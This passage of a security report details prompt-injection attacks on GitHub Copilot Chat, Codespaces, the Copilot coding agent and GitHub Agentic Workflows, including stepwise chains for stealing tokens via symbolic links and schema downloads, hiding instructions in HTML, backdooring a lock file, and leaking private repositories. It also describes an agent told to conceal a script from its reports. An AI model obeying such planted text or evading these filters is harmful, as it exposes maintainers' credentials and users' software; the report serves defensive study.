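The fix blocked the route by which data left the chat but did not change what Chat could read. GitHub still documents hidden comments. It filters them out before its coding agent reads an issue or pull request, but neither Legit Security nor SecurityWeek mentions a similar filter for Chat. A commenter in the Hacker News thread pointed out that such a filter would make sense because the templates that use hidden comments address human contributors. With a filter, planted text would have to be visible and so would be easier to notice, but Copilot could still follow it, as it did in Mayraz's first test.

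Disabling images also did not prevent misleading answers, such as the recommendation of a malicious package. It did not in itself affect links either, and Mayraz's earlier method, in which the user clicks a link with private data attached, needs no images. The summary on Vulners mentions warnings before links in Copilot's "client interfaces", which may include github.com. A warning would give the user a chance to stop. Another commenter asked whether GitHub had fixed the link method, but nobody in the thread knew.

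The widest gap is in permissions, because even after the fix, a stranger's text could enter the same conversation as private code that the stranger had no right to read. One commenter argued that Copilot should have only the access shared by everyone whose text it is reading. For a pull request from an outsider, that would normally mean access to public repositories only. Someone else suggested restricting Chat to reading the current repository, which is close to the coding agent's default.

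Either rule would have stopped CamoLeak from reaching the private repository, and would also protect against routes out of the chat that nobody has found yet. But Chat could no longer tell a maintainer whether a proposed change to a public library would break their company's private code, which is a reasonable thing to ask. GitHub could reduce this inconvenience by having Chat ask the user for permission before it draws on a private repository in a conversation that includes a stranger's text. In an attack, the user would see a request unrelated to their question and could refuse it before the data leaked.

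### Whether images have returned

Since fixing CamoLeak, GitHub has expanded the image uploads that Copilot accepts. GitHub (2025) introduced uploads to Chat on github.com in April 2025, before Mayraz found the flaw, so that users could ask about screenshots and diagrams. GitHub's *Copilot vision is generally available* (2026) announced in July 2026 that the feature now covered all subscribers and included PDFs. CamoLeak instead relied on replies that made the browser fetch images from addresses the model had written, and GitHub does not appear to have announced that replies can do this again.

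Uploads also carry a risk, though a smaller one. A screenshot or PDF from a stranger can contain instructions, as a pull request can, but the attacker would still need a way to get the data out.

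## RoguePilot and the repository token in GitHub Codespaces

In February 2026, the cloud security company Orca Security published RoguePilot, an attack on Copilot in GitHub Codespaces that GitHub had already fixed. CamoLeak began when a maintainer asked Chat about a stranger's pull request, but in RoguePilot the user only had to click a button on an issue for Copilot to receive a stranger's instructions. The researcher Roi Nisimi demonstrated that the attack could steal a GITHUB_TOKEN with write access to a repository's code. Neither Orca nor the press reports mention a real victim.

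### How the issue became the prompt

A Codespace keeps the project's files in their own folder, inside a Docker container on one of GitHub's cloud machines. Developers can open one from several places on github.com. If they start from a pull request or a commit, the Codespace loads that version of the files. If they start from an issue, it loads the main branch and Copilot begins work on the issue.

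GitHub introduced this last option as a public preview on 11 April 2025. According to GitHub's *VSCode Copilot agent mode in Codespaces* (2025), a button beside the issue opened a new Codespace in another browser tab and turned on agent mode, with the issue body as context. Copilot then analysed the code and suggested changes.

In RoguePilot, Copilot received the planted text as soon as the Codespace opened. Orca calls this passive prompt injection, a form of indirect prompt injection in which the model processes the hostile content automatically. In most of the earlier attacks, the developer first had to ask Copilot something that led it to read the planted text.

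The button also gave the planted text more authority, because the issue's description took the place of the developer's request. If the description had arrived as the result of a tool call, a well-trained model should have given it less weight. The developer had asked no separate question, so the model had little basis for treating an instruction in the issue as unrelated to the task.

Nisimi first tested this with an ordinary request for a dark mode, followed by a line that told Copilot to talk like a pirate, which it did. Any maintainer could have seen that line, so he then hid his instructions in HTML comments, as Mayraz had done in CamoLeak. GitHub removes these comments before its coding agent reads an issue, but they evidently still reached Copilot in a Codespace.

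### The steps of the attack

Nisimi needed Copilot to find the token and send it out, using only actions that would look normal or need no approval. The attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker opens a pull request that contains a symbolic link, and an issue that refers to the pull request and hides instructions for Copilot.
2. A maintainer clicks the button on the issue. A Codespace opens on the main branch, and Copilot receives the issue's description.
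3. Copilot uses its terminal tool to check out the pull request, which copies the attacker's version of the files, including the link, into the workspace.
4. Copilot reads the link as if it were an ordinary project file and receives the contents of a file that holds the GITHUB_TOKEN.
5. Copilot creates a JSON file whose schema address is on the attacker's server and includes the token.
6. VS Code tries to download the schema, which sends the token to the attacker.

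The maintainer doesn't have to accept the pull request. It only has to exist, so that Copilot can fetch it.

The last two steps are Marzouk's schema leak, which Nisimi knew from earlier research with him on Cursor. Codespaces allowed schema downloads by default.

### The symbolic link

A symbolic link is a file that contains only the path of another file. When a program opens the link, the operating system normally gives it the other file's contents. Git stores that path but not the other file's contents, so an attacker can publish a link to a file they have never seen.

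Nisimi's link worked because every Codespace keeps its user's secrets in a file at the same path, outside the project folder. Such a link may lead nowhere on the attacker's own computer, but once Copilot had checked out the pull request on the maintainer's cloud machine, Nisimi's link pointed to the maintainer's secrets.

Copilot's safeguards against reading or writing files outside the project checked only the link's own location, which was inside the project, and not the location it pointed to. VS Code's patch tool had a similar weakness with moved files. After Stepankin's audit, GitHub announced a confirmation for reading files outside the workspace, but a link can defeat that too by making the outside file look like part of the project.

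The token was also available as an environment variable, which Copilot could have printed with a terminal command. Orca does not explain why its attack used the file instead. One likely reason is that a request to print credentials would have made a maintainer suspicious, whereas checking out a pull request mentioned in the issue looks routine.

Orca says Copilot carried out the instructions silently, but does not say whether VS Code asked for approval before the checkout. If VS Code did ask, as it normally does before such commands, the attack needed one approval as well as the click on the button, though a busy maintainer would probably have given it. Orca also does not report a success rate.

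### What the token permitted

GitHub's *Default environment variables for your codespace* describes the GITHUB_TOKEN as a signed token that represents the user and works with GitHub's API, which lets programs use the site. What a thief can do with the token depends on who opened the Codespace and how. The table is based on the rules in GitHub's security guide for Codespaces.

| How the developer opened the Codespace | What the token can do |
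|---|---|
| With write access to the repository | Read and change the repository |
| With read access only | Copy the code; after a commit or a new branch, also change the developer's own fork |
| With permission for other repositories added | Read, and in some cases change, those repositories too |
| From a fork's pull request to a public repository | Access the fork and open pull requests on the original |
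| From a fork's pull request to a private repository | Access both the fork and the original |

A fork is a separate copy of a repository under another account, and outsiders normally use one to propose changes. As the fourth row shows, GitHub already limits the token when a maintainer opens a Codespace directly from an outsider's pull request to a public project. It also keeps the maintainer's own Codespaces secrets, such as passwords for other services, out of that environment.

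RoguePilot avoided this limit because the maintainer opened the Codespace from an issue, before Copilot brought in the outsider's files. GitHub therefore issued a token with the maintainer's usual write access. GitHub's guide doesn't describe any reduction in that access when someone checks out a pull request in a Codespace that is already running.

With a maintainer's token, an attacker could add malicious code to the project. In separate research on Codespaces, Orca Security pointed out that the attacker could push this code as a verified maintainer, so the project's users would have little reason to doubt it. Anyone who then installed or updated the software could end up running the attacker's code, in what is known as a supply chain attack.

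Orca calls the result a full repository takeover, but the steps it published end when the token reaches Orca's server. According to GitHub's guide, the token has read and write access, whereas an owner can also delete the repository or remove other maintainers. A project can also require a second person to review changes before they reach the main branch, which would make the attack harder. Many small projects have no such rule, so write access is enough to control what their users receive.

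The attacker would also have to use the token before it expires. GitHub issues a new token whenever a Codespace starts or restarts, and each one expires automatically after a period meant to cover a typical working day, which is plenty of time for a script that is waiting for the token.

Orca's separate research found that an attacker could also exchange a stolen token for access to Copilot's paid models, at the victim's expense. If the victim's company had connected internal documents to Copilot as a knowledge base, the attacker might be able to ask questions about them.

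### What is known about the fix

Orca says GitHub responded promptly and worked with it throughout the repair, but gives no date for its report or the fix. The flaw cannot have existed in this form before GitHub introduced the button in April 2025. The Hacker News reported in February 2026 that Microsoft had patched it, while SecurityWeek's *GitHub Issues Abused in Copilot Attack Leading to Repository Takeover* credits GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The discovery, report and repair therefore all took place within about ten months.

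None of the three accounts gives a CVE number or describes what GitHub changed. The flaw in Microsoft's *CVE-2026-65675 CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* also involves files outside the workspace, but it lets the agent write them, whereas RoguePilot depended on the agent reading one.

GitHub could have stopped Orca's demonstration by changing any one of several steps, so it's unclear from the word "patched" how much of the chain remains. If GitHub blocked only the symbolic link, for example, a stranger could still direct Copilot through an issue. If it blocked only schema downloads, Copilot could still read the token, and an attacker would look for another way to send it out.

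Orca recommends safer defaults for companies that build such tools, but there is no public confirmation that GitHub adopted any of them in response to RoguePilot. The broadest recommendation is to treat text from repositories, issues and pull requests as untrusted and to stop passing it to agents automatically. This would have stopped the attack at the start, but GitHub may not have adopted it. In a May 2026 post, ahacker1 still described Copilot as running an issue's description automatically after a click on the same button, but didn't say when they had last tested this.

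GitHub could keep most of the convenience by opening the Codespace but waiting for the developer to press "send". The developer could read the prompt before sending it, provided that the prompt showed the hidden comments.

Orca also wants companies to turn off automatic schema downloads or restrict them heavily. Cursor turned them off by default after the earlier research. VS Code has a setting that limits downloads to trusted domains, according to *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a discussion on Cursor's forum that doesn't connect the setting to RoguePilot. Limiting downloads this way would block a request to an unfamiliar server while letting developers keep the schemas they use every day. Keeping them matters to users, and the Cursor discussion began with a complaint about lost JSON features.

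Orca advises that agents never follow a symbolic link out of the workspace. This is probably its easiest recommendation to adopt, because a program can check where a link leads before opening the file, and few coding tasks require the agent to read Codespaces' own secrets file. There is no public account of whether Copilot now follows this advice.

Orca also advises giving tokens less access and making them expire sooner. GitHub's guide shows that tokens already expire and vary in scope, but a maintainer's token still allows changes to the whole repository. GitHub could go further by treating a stranger's issue like a stranger's pull request. The Codespace would start with a limited token, and the maintainer would grant write access when there was a change worth saving.

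### Checking out the pull request can be dangerous by itself

Orca's other Codespaces research suggests that RoguePilot's later steps may not always be necessary. Orca found that Codespaces automatically applies certain configuration files in a project when a developer opens a new Codespace or checks out a pull request in an existing one. These files can run commands on the cloud machine without the developer's approval. A malicious pull request could therefore steal the token without using a model, if a maintainer checked it out to test it.

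Microsoft told Orca that this behaviour was by design and that its controls for trusted repositories limited the risk. That reply was about the configuration files, not RoguePilot, which GitHub fixed.

The two findings could be more serious in combination. RoguePilot made Copilot check out a stranger's pull request. If that pull request contained one of these configuration files, the checkout might immediately run the attacker's command. Orca does not report testing this. If it works, a fix for symbolic links or schema downloads would not prevent it, and GitHub would need to stop the issue from triggering the checkout.

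### What a cloud machine protects

RoguePilot took place inside a Codespace and did not touch the maintainer's laptop. GitHub gives each Codespace its own newly built virtual machine, and blocks incoming connections from the internet and traffic between Codespaces. Code that an attacker ran in the Codespace would have no direct access to the personal files, browser sessions or other projects on the maintainer's laptop.

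A Codespace can make outgoing connections, and RoguePilot needed only one. GitHub also gives the Codespace a token for the repository so that it can save the developer's work. GitHub's *Securing developer workspace* recommends using environments such as Codespaces to separate development tools from the host computer, and granting the minimal possible privileges for Git access. RoguePilot's victim would have had the separation but not the minimal privileges.

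In some ways the token is easier to steal from a Codespace than from a laptop. Orca notes that a local copy of VS Code keeps the token in the operating system's protected password store, while a Codespace holds it as plain text in an environment variable. The secrets file is in the same place in every Codespace, so one symbolic link works against any maintainer who clicks the button.

GitHub advises developers to open only repositories they know and trust. A maintainer who clicked the button would have been following that advice, because the repository was their own. Only the issue and the pull request came from a stranger.

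VS Code's Settings Sync can also bypass the separation between the codespace and the laptop. It copies a developer's preferences between machines, and GitHub warns that it can carry malicious content with them. It is off by default for Codespaces in the browser, where the issue button opens them. If a developer turns it on, a harmful setting could spread from the cloud machine to their own computer, so GitHub recommends allowing it only for selected trusted repositories.

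## Attacks on the Copilot agent that works on issues and pull requests

The Copilot coding agent also works on a temporary machine in GitHub's cloud, but no developer approves its tool calls as it works. A maintainer assigns it an issue and later receives a pull request to review. On a public project, anyone with a GitHub account can write the issue. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that such an issue could make the agent expose a project's credentials or add a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to control software. These were demonstrations, and the researchers reported no real victims.

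### From an assigned issue to a pull request

The agent acknowledges an assignment by adding an eyes emoji to the issue. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, it then creates a branch whose name starts with `copilot/`, opens a draft pull request and begins a session. The session runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs such as testing a program after each change. The agent edits the code there, runs the project's tests and pushes commits to its branch as it goes. GitHub ends any session that reaches 59 minutes. When the agent finishes, it asks the maintainer for a review.

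*Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes what the model receives. The researchers filed an issue asking the agent to write its context into a text file. In that file, Copilot's standing instructions came first, followed by the issue's title and description inside labelled tags. A model can misreport its context, but the attack the researchers based on the file worked.

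The agent treats the issue description as its task, even if a stranger wrote it, as Copilot did in RoguePilot. In the threat model it published for the agent in November 2025, GitHub asked whether the order comes from the person who filed the issue or the person who assigned it, and answered that the agent works with the permissions of the person who started it. An outsider can therefore write instructions that the agent carries out with a maintainer's permissions.

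GitHub relies on people to check the agent's work. The agent cannot merge its own pull request, and the person who asked for the work cannot approve it, so a project that requires approvals needs a second reviewer. By default, the project's automated GitHub Actions workflows do not run on the agent's code until someone with write access allows them to. GitHub also names the developer who assigned the issue as co-author of the agent's commits and links each commit to a log of the session.

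### The firewall, secret scanning and environment filter

The firewall limits the addresses that the agent's commands can contact. GitHub always allows the hosts that Copilot uses to communicate with GitHub. By default, it also allows a recommended list of package registries and similar sites, so that the agent can install a project's dependencies. If the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it.

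Since July 2025, maintainers have been able to allow more hosts, drop the recommended list of allowed hosts, or turn the firewall off, according to GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025). The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not MCP servers or the project's own setup steps. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get around it.

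Before the agent's changes reach the repository, secret scanning checks them for text that looks like a password or an access token. This should stop the agent from publishing a credential in a commit, whether by mistake or because of planted text. GitHub also analyses the new code for security flaws and checks new dependencies against a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities.

The environment filter protects the agent's credentials, which its software needs to work with GitHub and the model. A program normally passes its environment variables, including any credentials, to the programs it starts. The filter removes sensitive variables before the agent runs a command, so a command that prints its environment should not reveal a token. The security researcher Aonan Guan found the filter in the agent's code, according to ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential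 Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's post.

GitHub also tries to limit what an attacker can steal. It does not automatically give the agent the secrets used by a project's other automated jobs, and it revokes the agent's GitHub token when the session ends.

### An issue that changed after the maintainer assigned it

GitHub released the agent as a public preview on 19 May 2025. Two days later, the researcher adnanthekhan reported a way to use it to steal a project's secrets. *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes the method.

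The attacker files a harmless feature request and waits for a maintainer to assign it to Copilot. In the few seconds before Copilot reads the issue, the attacker edits it to add instructions. The attacker then restores the original text and deletes the edit from the issue's history. The issue therefore looks safe to the maintainer both before and after the attack.

The planted instructions made Copilot add a workflow to its branch. GitHub required a maintainer's approval for any workflow run that Copilot triggered, but other people could still trigger a workflow that Copilot had written. The attacker could open a pull request against Copilot's branch from an ordinary account, and the workflow would run at once, with access to the repository's secrets and a GITHUB_TOKEN that had write permissions.

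GitHub blocked that trigger within two days of the report and prevented the late edits in July. It rated the flaw high severity and paid a bounty. François Proulx of Boost Security independently found the same flaw a few days after adnanthekhan.

The late edit probably made the report much stronger, because no maintainer could have seen the instructions before assigning the issue. In the demonstration, adnanthekhan put the instructions in the query string of a URL, where few maintainers would look, but without the late edit GitHub could still have regarded them as text the maintainer should have checked.

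adnanthekhan also reported another route on 22 May, found that it still worked on 2 December, and withheld the details until GitHub could fix it.

### How Trail of Bits hid its instructions

In August 2025, Trail of Bits showed that an attacker could use the agent without making a late edit or triggering a workflow. Its researchers built a small Python web application and filed an issue asking for Spanish and French versions. They wanted Copilot to add a backdoor along with the translations, in a pull request that a maintainer would merge.

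The researchers hid their text inside the HTML for a picture. They couldn't use HTML comments, as Mayraz did in CamoLeak and Nisimi did in RoguePilot, because GitHub removed comments before the agent read the issue. GitHub's website didn't display the hidden text, so a maintainer saw only a polite request for two more languages. The filter removed the outer picture tags but passed the inner tags, with the planted text in them, to the model.

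The planted text imitated a conversation in which the user adds requirements and the assistant agrees to follow them. Trail of Bits included the agreement to make a later refusal less likely. The agent could not distinguish invented tags from the real ones around the issue, so it could not reliably detect that the conversation was fake.

The researchers first tried this on Copilot Chat with a harmless instruction. When they asked Chat about the issue and then for a list of security vendors, it named Trail of Bits ten times.

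For the backdoor, the text described the attacker's script as a security check that would work only if nobody knew about it. This gave Copilot a reason to run the script and to leave it out of its plans and descriptions. The deception affected what Copilot wrote about its work, but the maintainer should still have been able to find the command in the session log.

### Why the approved download address mattered

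Each extra step is another chance for the model to refuse or make a mistake, so Trail of Bits designed the attack to need only one extra command from Copilot. The command downloaded and ran a script that carried out the rest of the attack.

The firewall did not block the attacker's script because its list of allowed addresses included `raw.githubusercontent.com`, which serves individual files from GitHub repositories. Anyone can open a free account, publish a script in a repository and get an address on that host, and the firewall did not check who had written the file.

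If the attacker had used an unapproved address, the download would have failed, and Copilot would have added a warning to the pull request showing the blocked command, which the planted text was meant to conceal.

Maintainers could already remove the recommended list by then, but doing so would probably not have helped, because GitHub describes the list as covering package sources and similar sites and allows its own hosts separately. The current firewall accepts rules for a single path on a site, so GitHub could in principle allow downloads from the project's own repository and block those from a stranger's. That would make the attack less reliable but not impossible, because the attacker could have used the planted text to ask Copilot to make the script's changes itself.

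### A backdoor in the lock file

The script changed `uv.lock`, a file that records the exact packages a Python project uses and where to download them. It replaced one package's address with that of a malicious version, so the application's own code did not have to contain anything suspicious.

Trail of Bits chose this file because programmers rarely review changes to lock files and even more rarely check each address in them. A program generates these files, and a small change to a project can alter many lines. The language request would also have given reviewers an innocent reason to expect an edited lock file, since Copilot needed a new package, `flask-babel`, to handle translations.

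Once the application was running with the malicious package, it would execute any command sent in a particular header, an extra field included with a web request. Trail of Bits used the header to read a list of user accounts from a test copy of the application on a local machine.

The attack worked only if the maintainer assigned the issue, merged the pull request and deployed the new version. The best chance to stop it was before merging, because the malicious address was visible in the proposed changes. The maintainer did not have to approve the download or run anything on their own computer.

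GitHub's current checks on the agent's work might not catch this backdoor either. A database of known malware would not list a package that an attacker had just made, and an analysis of the project's code might not examine the package's contents. Copilot code review now also checks the agent's work and might flag an unusual download address. A rule that lock files may refer only to approved package registries would be more dependable, because it would not rely on a person or a model detecting the address.

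Trail of Bits does not report a success rate or a response from GitHub. In its November threat model, GitHub wrote that it tries to remove text hidden with Unicode characters or HTML tags before the agent reads it. This filtering may cover the picture method, but GitHub does not mention the demonstration.

### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026, Guan published an attack he called Comment and Control, a play on "command and control". A careful reviewer could stop the Trail of Bits attack by refusing to merge, but Guan's attack finished before the review began. The attacker needs no server, because the instructions arrive in a GitHub issue and the stolen data comes back in a GitHub pull request.

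Guan first found the method in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review. With Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, he then tested it on other agents, and it also worked against Google's Gemini CLI Action and the Copilot coding agent. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Copilot was the hardest of the three to trigger because a maintainer had to assign the issue first. The maintainer did not have to do anything else.

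The issue contained a short visible request for debugging, with further instructions hidden in an HTML comment. This request was less convincing than the one for Spanish and French, and a maintainer might have wondered why a stranger wanted it done. But the hidden instructions did not depend on the visible wording, so an attacker could have used a better cover story.

Guan's use of an HTML comment is hard to reconcile with reports that GitHub removes such comments. Trail of Bits found that it did in August 2025, and GitHub's documentation still described the filter in April 2026. The filter may have missed Guan's version or failed for a time. GitHub has not publicly explained the difference, and maintainers would be unwise to assume that the filter catches everything.

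Copilot followed the hidden instructions, collected credentials from its own environment and committed them to its branch in a file. All three runtime protections failed. The environment filter left the credentials accessible, secret scanning did not detect them in the commit, and the firewall did not stop them from leaving the environment.

The firewall was unlikely to stop this, because it has to let the agent send its work to GitHub. On a public project, the attacker only had to view the pull request and download the file, and anyone else who found it could have done the same.

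The maintainer might have noticed that the file was oddly large, at 158 kilobytes, but refusing to merge the pull request would not have helped because the credentials were already visible.

### What the stolen credentials could do

Guan recovered four credentials:

- `GITHUB_TOKEN`
- `GITHUB_COPILOT_API_TOKEN`
- `GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN`
- `COPILOT_JOB_NONCE`

The post shows that Guan obtained these values but not that he used them, so it is unclear how much damage they would have allowed. Judging by its name, the Copilot API token probably lets the agent use Copilot's models. A nonce is usually a value that a system accepts only once or for a single job.

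GitHub says it revokes the agent's GitHub token at the end of the session, which lasts no more than 59 minutes. The agent pushes commits while it works, so an attacker watching the branch might have had some time to use the token, but it probably would not have worked a day later. GitHub does not say whether it revokes the other three credentials at the same time.

Secrets that maintainers add themselves could stay useful to an attacker for longer. GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* explains that maintainers can give the agent secrets for reaching private resources or setting up MCP servers, and introduces an easier way to manage them than configuring each repository separately. Guan warns that the attack can expose any secret in the agent's environment. If a company gives its agent a password for a private package registry, that password may keep working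 long after the session and give access to far more than one repository.

### GitHub's response and the $500 bounty

Guan reported the flaw through HackerOne. GitHub first closed the report, calling the flaw a known issue without significant security risk and saying it could not reproduce the attack. Guan replied with the part of the agent's code that filtered credentials. The filter was strong evidence that GitHub did not want the agent to read them.

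GitHub reopened the report and paid $500. It called the flaw "a previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* dates the payment to March 2026 and reports that GitHub did not assign a CVE or publish an advisory.

The Next Web argues that users of older versions may never learn that they are at risk. This argument works well for software that customers update themselves, but less well for the Copilot coding agent, because GitHub runs it on its own machines and customers have no old version to replace. An advisory would still have been useful, because maintainers could have looked for suspicious issues and replaced any secrets they had given the agent. Guan recommends checking issues previously assigned to Copilot for hidden comments.

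The Next Web also refers to vulnerabilities "already being exploited in the wild", but it names no victim of Comment and Control, and neither Guan nor SecurityWeek reports one.

Under its bug bounty rules, GitHub does not pay for reports that an issue can steer the coding agent within the repository it was assigned to, or that the agent proposed insecure code. It may pay if the agent reaches a repository, secret or network resource beyond its assigned repository, or if its changes reach a protected branch without the required review.

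Under those rules, the Trail of Bits backdoor would probably earn no reward, since a maintainer reviews and merges it. adnanthekhan's attack should qualify because it ran a workflow without the approval that GitHub required. It is less clear whether Guan's attack qualifies. The credentials were inside the agent's own environment, but the rules allow a reward for bypassing an enforced safety control, and Guan bypassed several.

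### What GitHub changed afterwards

GitHub does not appear to have announced a specific fix for Comment and Control. HackerOne lists the report as resolved, but in its message GitHub promised only to explore further restrictions, so the status does not mean that the attack has stopped working.

On 3 April 2026, after the bounty and shortly before Guan's post, GitHub gave organizations more control over the agent's firewall. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains that administrators can now keep the firewall on in every repository and prevent individual projects from adding their own exceptions. By default, each repository still uses its own settings. The change can prevent a careless project from opening the agent to the whole internet, but it would not have stopped Guan's attack, which sent data out through GitHub.

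Keeping credentials off the machine where the model's commands run would give more protection. The agent is already not allowed to run `git push` directly, and its software pushes the commits for it. If that software ran on a separate machine that held the tokens, there would be none on the agent's machine for a command to steal, and it would matter less whether secret scanning recognised them. Maintainers' own secrets would be harder to move, because the agent sometimes needs them to build or test the project.

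### Starting the agent without an assignment

In all of these attacks, the maintainer's decision to assign an issue was an obstacle for the attacker, but GitHub has since made that step optional. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in June that an automation can start the agent when someone creates an issue, or creates or updates a pull request. In August, GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) added comments as a trigger, and the maintainer chooses the text that starts the run.

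By default, events from people without write access do not trigger the agent, so a stranger cannot start it directly. If a maintainer turns this rule off, an attack like Guan's could begin as soon as someone files an issue, as it did with the other two agents. GitHub's *About automations* also describes two limits on the damage: the maintainer chooses which tools each automation can use, and the person who created the automation cannot approve its pull requests. An automation that only labels issues does not need the tool for creating pull requests, and without that tool it would be much harder to use as a return channel.

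The default rule checks who triggered the event, who may not be the person who wrote the text. For example, a maintainer might post the trigger comment under a stranger's issue to have Copilot investigate an error log. The automation would run because the maintainer has write access, and the agent would probably have to read the stranger's log.

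## GitLost and private repositories read by GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows also start an agent when someone opens or assigns an issue, but the project's owner chooses which company's agent runs and can extend what it reads. *GitLost* (July 2026), by Sasi Levi of the security company Noma Security, describes how a public issue made one of these workflows post the contents of a private repository in a comment. The workflow in Levi's test almost certainly ran on Anthropic's Claude, although these workflows can also run on Copilot. GitLost is therefore evidence about a GitHub product that Copilot users may rely on, and only indirectly about Copilot.

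### How an agentic workflow runs

GitHub released a technical preview of Agentic Workflows in February 2026 and moved them to public preview on 11 June, according to KDnuggets' *Getting Started with GitHub Agentic Workflows*. A typical use is triage, in which the agent reads, labels and answers new issues before a maintainer gets to them.

The owner writes the job in a Markdown file. Settings at the top specify which event starts the job, which agent runs it and what the agent may do. The rest of the file is instructions in plain English. A GitHub tool converts the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow. Owners can choose Copilot, Claude, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini as the agent, according to GitHub's *gh aw*.

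mcp.directory's *GitLost*, which draws on the files from Noma's test, explains how the parts fit together. The agent runs in a container and reads repositories through GitHub's MCP server. A gateway starts that server and holds the access tokens, so the agent never handles them directly. The agent can't post anything directly either. It proposes a comment or a pull request, a separate job scans the proposal for threats, and another job with write permission carries it out.

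GitHub built these layers expecting an agent to try to read data it shouldn't and to "abuse legitimate channels to perform unwanted actions" (*Under the hood*, 2026). GitLost was this kind of attack, since the agent used only tools that the workflow allowed.

### Which agent Noma tested

The settings from Noma's public test repository, as reproduced by mcp.directory, specify Claude as the agent and `claude-opus-4-6` as the model. They are better evidence than Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), a news report that names Copilot as the agent that processed the issue.

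If Noma had chosen Copilot, the workflow would have had the same access to private files and the same way to publish a comment. But the test does not show whether a model running under Copilot would have followed the instructions in the issue. The Comment and Control attack on the Copilot coding agent suggests that one might, although that attack used different instructions and faced different protections.

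### From a public issue to a public comment

Noma's researchers used two of their own repositories, a public one called `poc` and a private one called `testlocal`. Their workflow started when someone assigned an issue in the public repository. It read the issue's title and description, and it could post one comment in reply and read the private repository.

The issue looked like a message from a sales executive after a customer meeting. It asked about a change to a login page's colours, then about the README in the public repository, and finally about the README in the private one. The agent fetched both files and answered all the questions in its reply, which the workflow posted publicly.

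CamoLeak and RoguePilot hid their instructions in HTML comments, but a maintainer could have read the whole GitLost request. It might have seemed reasonable, because employees do ask about files in other repositories. The agent had no good way to tell whether the writer worked for the company.

The private README contained only a title and a few words. As mcp.directory points out, the method would work just as well for a longer file, and an attacker could have asked for source code or internal plans. Maintainers could see the leaked text in the comment, but deleting the comment would not help if the attacker had already copied the text.

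Levi says the attacker only had to open an issue and wait. In this set-up, the issue also had to be assigned, and an outsider normally can't do that. Levi says an automation assigned it, whereas mcp.directory says the researchers did. Levi also reports that the attack worked with other triggers. If a workflow starts whenever someone opens an issue, the attacker doesn't need anyone to assign it.

### The guardrail failure

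According to Expert Insights, the agent refused the request for the private file when that was the only request. Noma tried different versions and found that adding one linking word made the request read as the next item in a routine list, and the agent answered it.

Accounts differ on which safeguard failed. Levi describes the model reframing its output instead of refusing, which suggests the weakness was in the model's judgement. mcp.directory attributes the failure to the separate job that scans proposed comments. If that job was running, both safeguards failed, because the model wrote the private text and the scan let it through.

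Noma published a successful run, which shows that the wording could work but not how often. The model's task was difficult because, to refuse for the right reason, it had to detect that one of two similar files was private, that its reply would be public and that the person asking might have no right to see the private file. Software can check the first two facts without a model, because GitHub records whether each repository is public or private.

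### What the agent can read by default

According to GitHub's documentation, an agentic workflow can by default read the repository where it runs and all public repositories, but not the organisation's other private repositories. To let the agent read those, an owner must add a personal access token, which carries chosen permissions from someone's account, or use a GitHub App, which can have narrower permissions, according to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*. By default, the Copilot coding agent reads only one repository.

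With the default settings, Noma's issue would not have exposed any private files. The researchers had to grant the wider access themselves, and critics of the disclosure focused on this step.

However, the workflow's settings did not show this wider access. They listed only read permissions for the workflow's own repository. GitHub lets owners store a token under a reserved name, which workflows can use even if their files don't mention it. Noma probably supplied its token this way. A reviewer who read only the workflow file could have concluded that the agent had no access to private code.

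The default for `allowed-repos` also made a broad token more dangerous. The setting can restrict the agent to some of the repositories a token covers, but it defaults to "all". If Noma had set it to "current", the agent could not have read the private README through its GitHub tools, even with the same token.

GitHub also has an integrity filter, which hides content from the agent unless it meets a chosen level of trust. On public repositories, the filter automatically requires the "approved" level. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, by GitHub's research group GitHub Next, gives the example of a triage agent that sees new issues only from trusted contributors. In March 2026, GitHub tightened these rules by removing an exemption for public repositories that used a GitHub App (GitHub, 2026).

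The filter should have been a serious obstacle to a stranger's issue. mcp.directory lists it among the defences active during the test but does not explain how the issue got past it. The researchers may have posted the issue from an account the project trusted, or the workflow may have passed the text to the model by a route the filter did not cover. If they used a trusted account, a real outsider would have found the attack harder than Noma's description suggests.

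In January 2026, GitHub's documentation described an even stronger protection, a "lockdown mode" that applied automatically to workflows in public repositories and kept the GitHub token from accessing private ones. That would have stopped GitLost, yet Noma's agent read the private file. GitHub may have changed the protection before the test, or the protection may have failed.

### GitHub's response and the July change

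Noma reported the problem to GitHub before publishing it, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*. Noma proposed that the documentation warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had neither added the warning nor changed the code, and had not replied to questions from the news site The Register. However, Callahan's *GitLost* reports that GitHub did update its documentation.

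On 12 July, six days after the disclosure, GitHub (2026) merged a change to Agentic Workflows that lets owners opt out of rules against the same kind of leak. These rules restrict the movement of private data to public places. One limits the agent to public repositories, and another depends on whether the place it writes to is public. GitHub also added a section about the rules to the documentation, which may explain why the reports differ.

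The rules were probably only weeks old, because the July change refers to version 1.15.0 of GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*, which was still at version 1.14.0 in late May. GitHub may have written the rules in response to Noma's private report, but the description of the July change does not mention GitLost.

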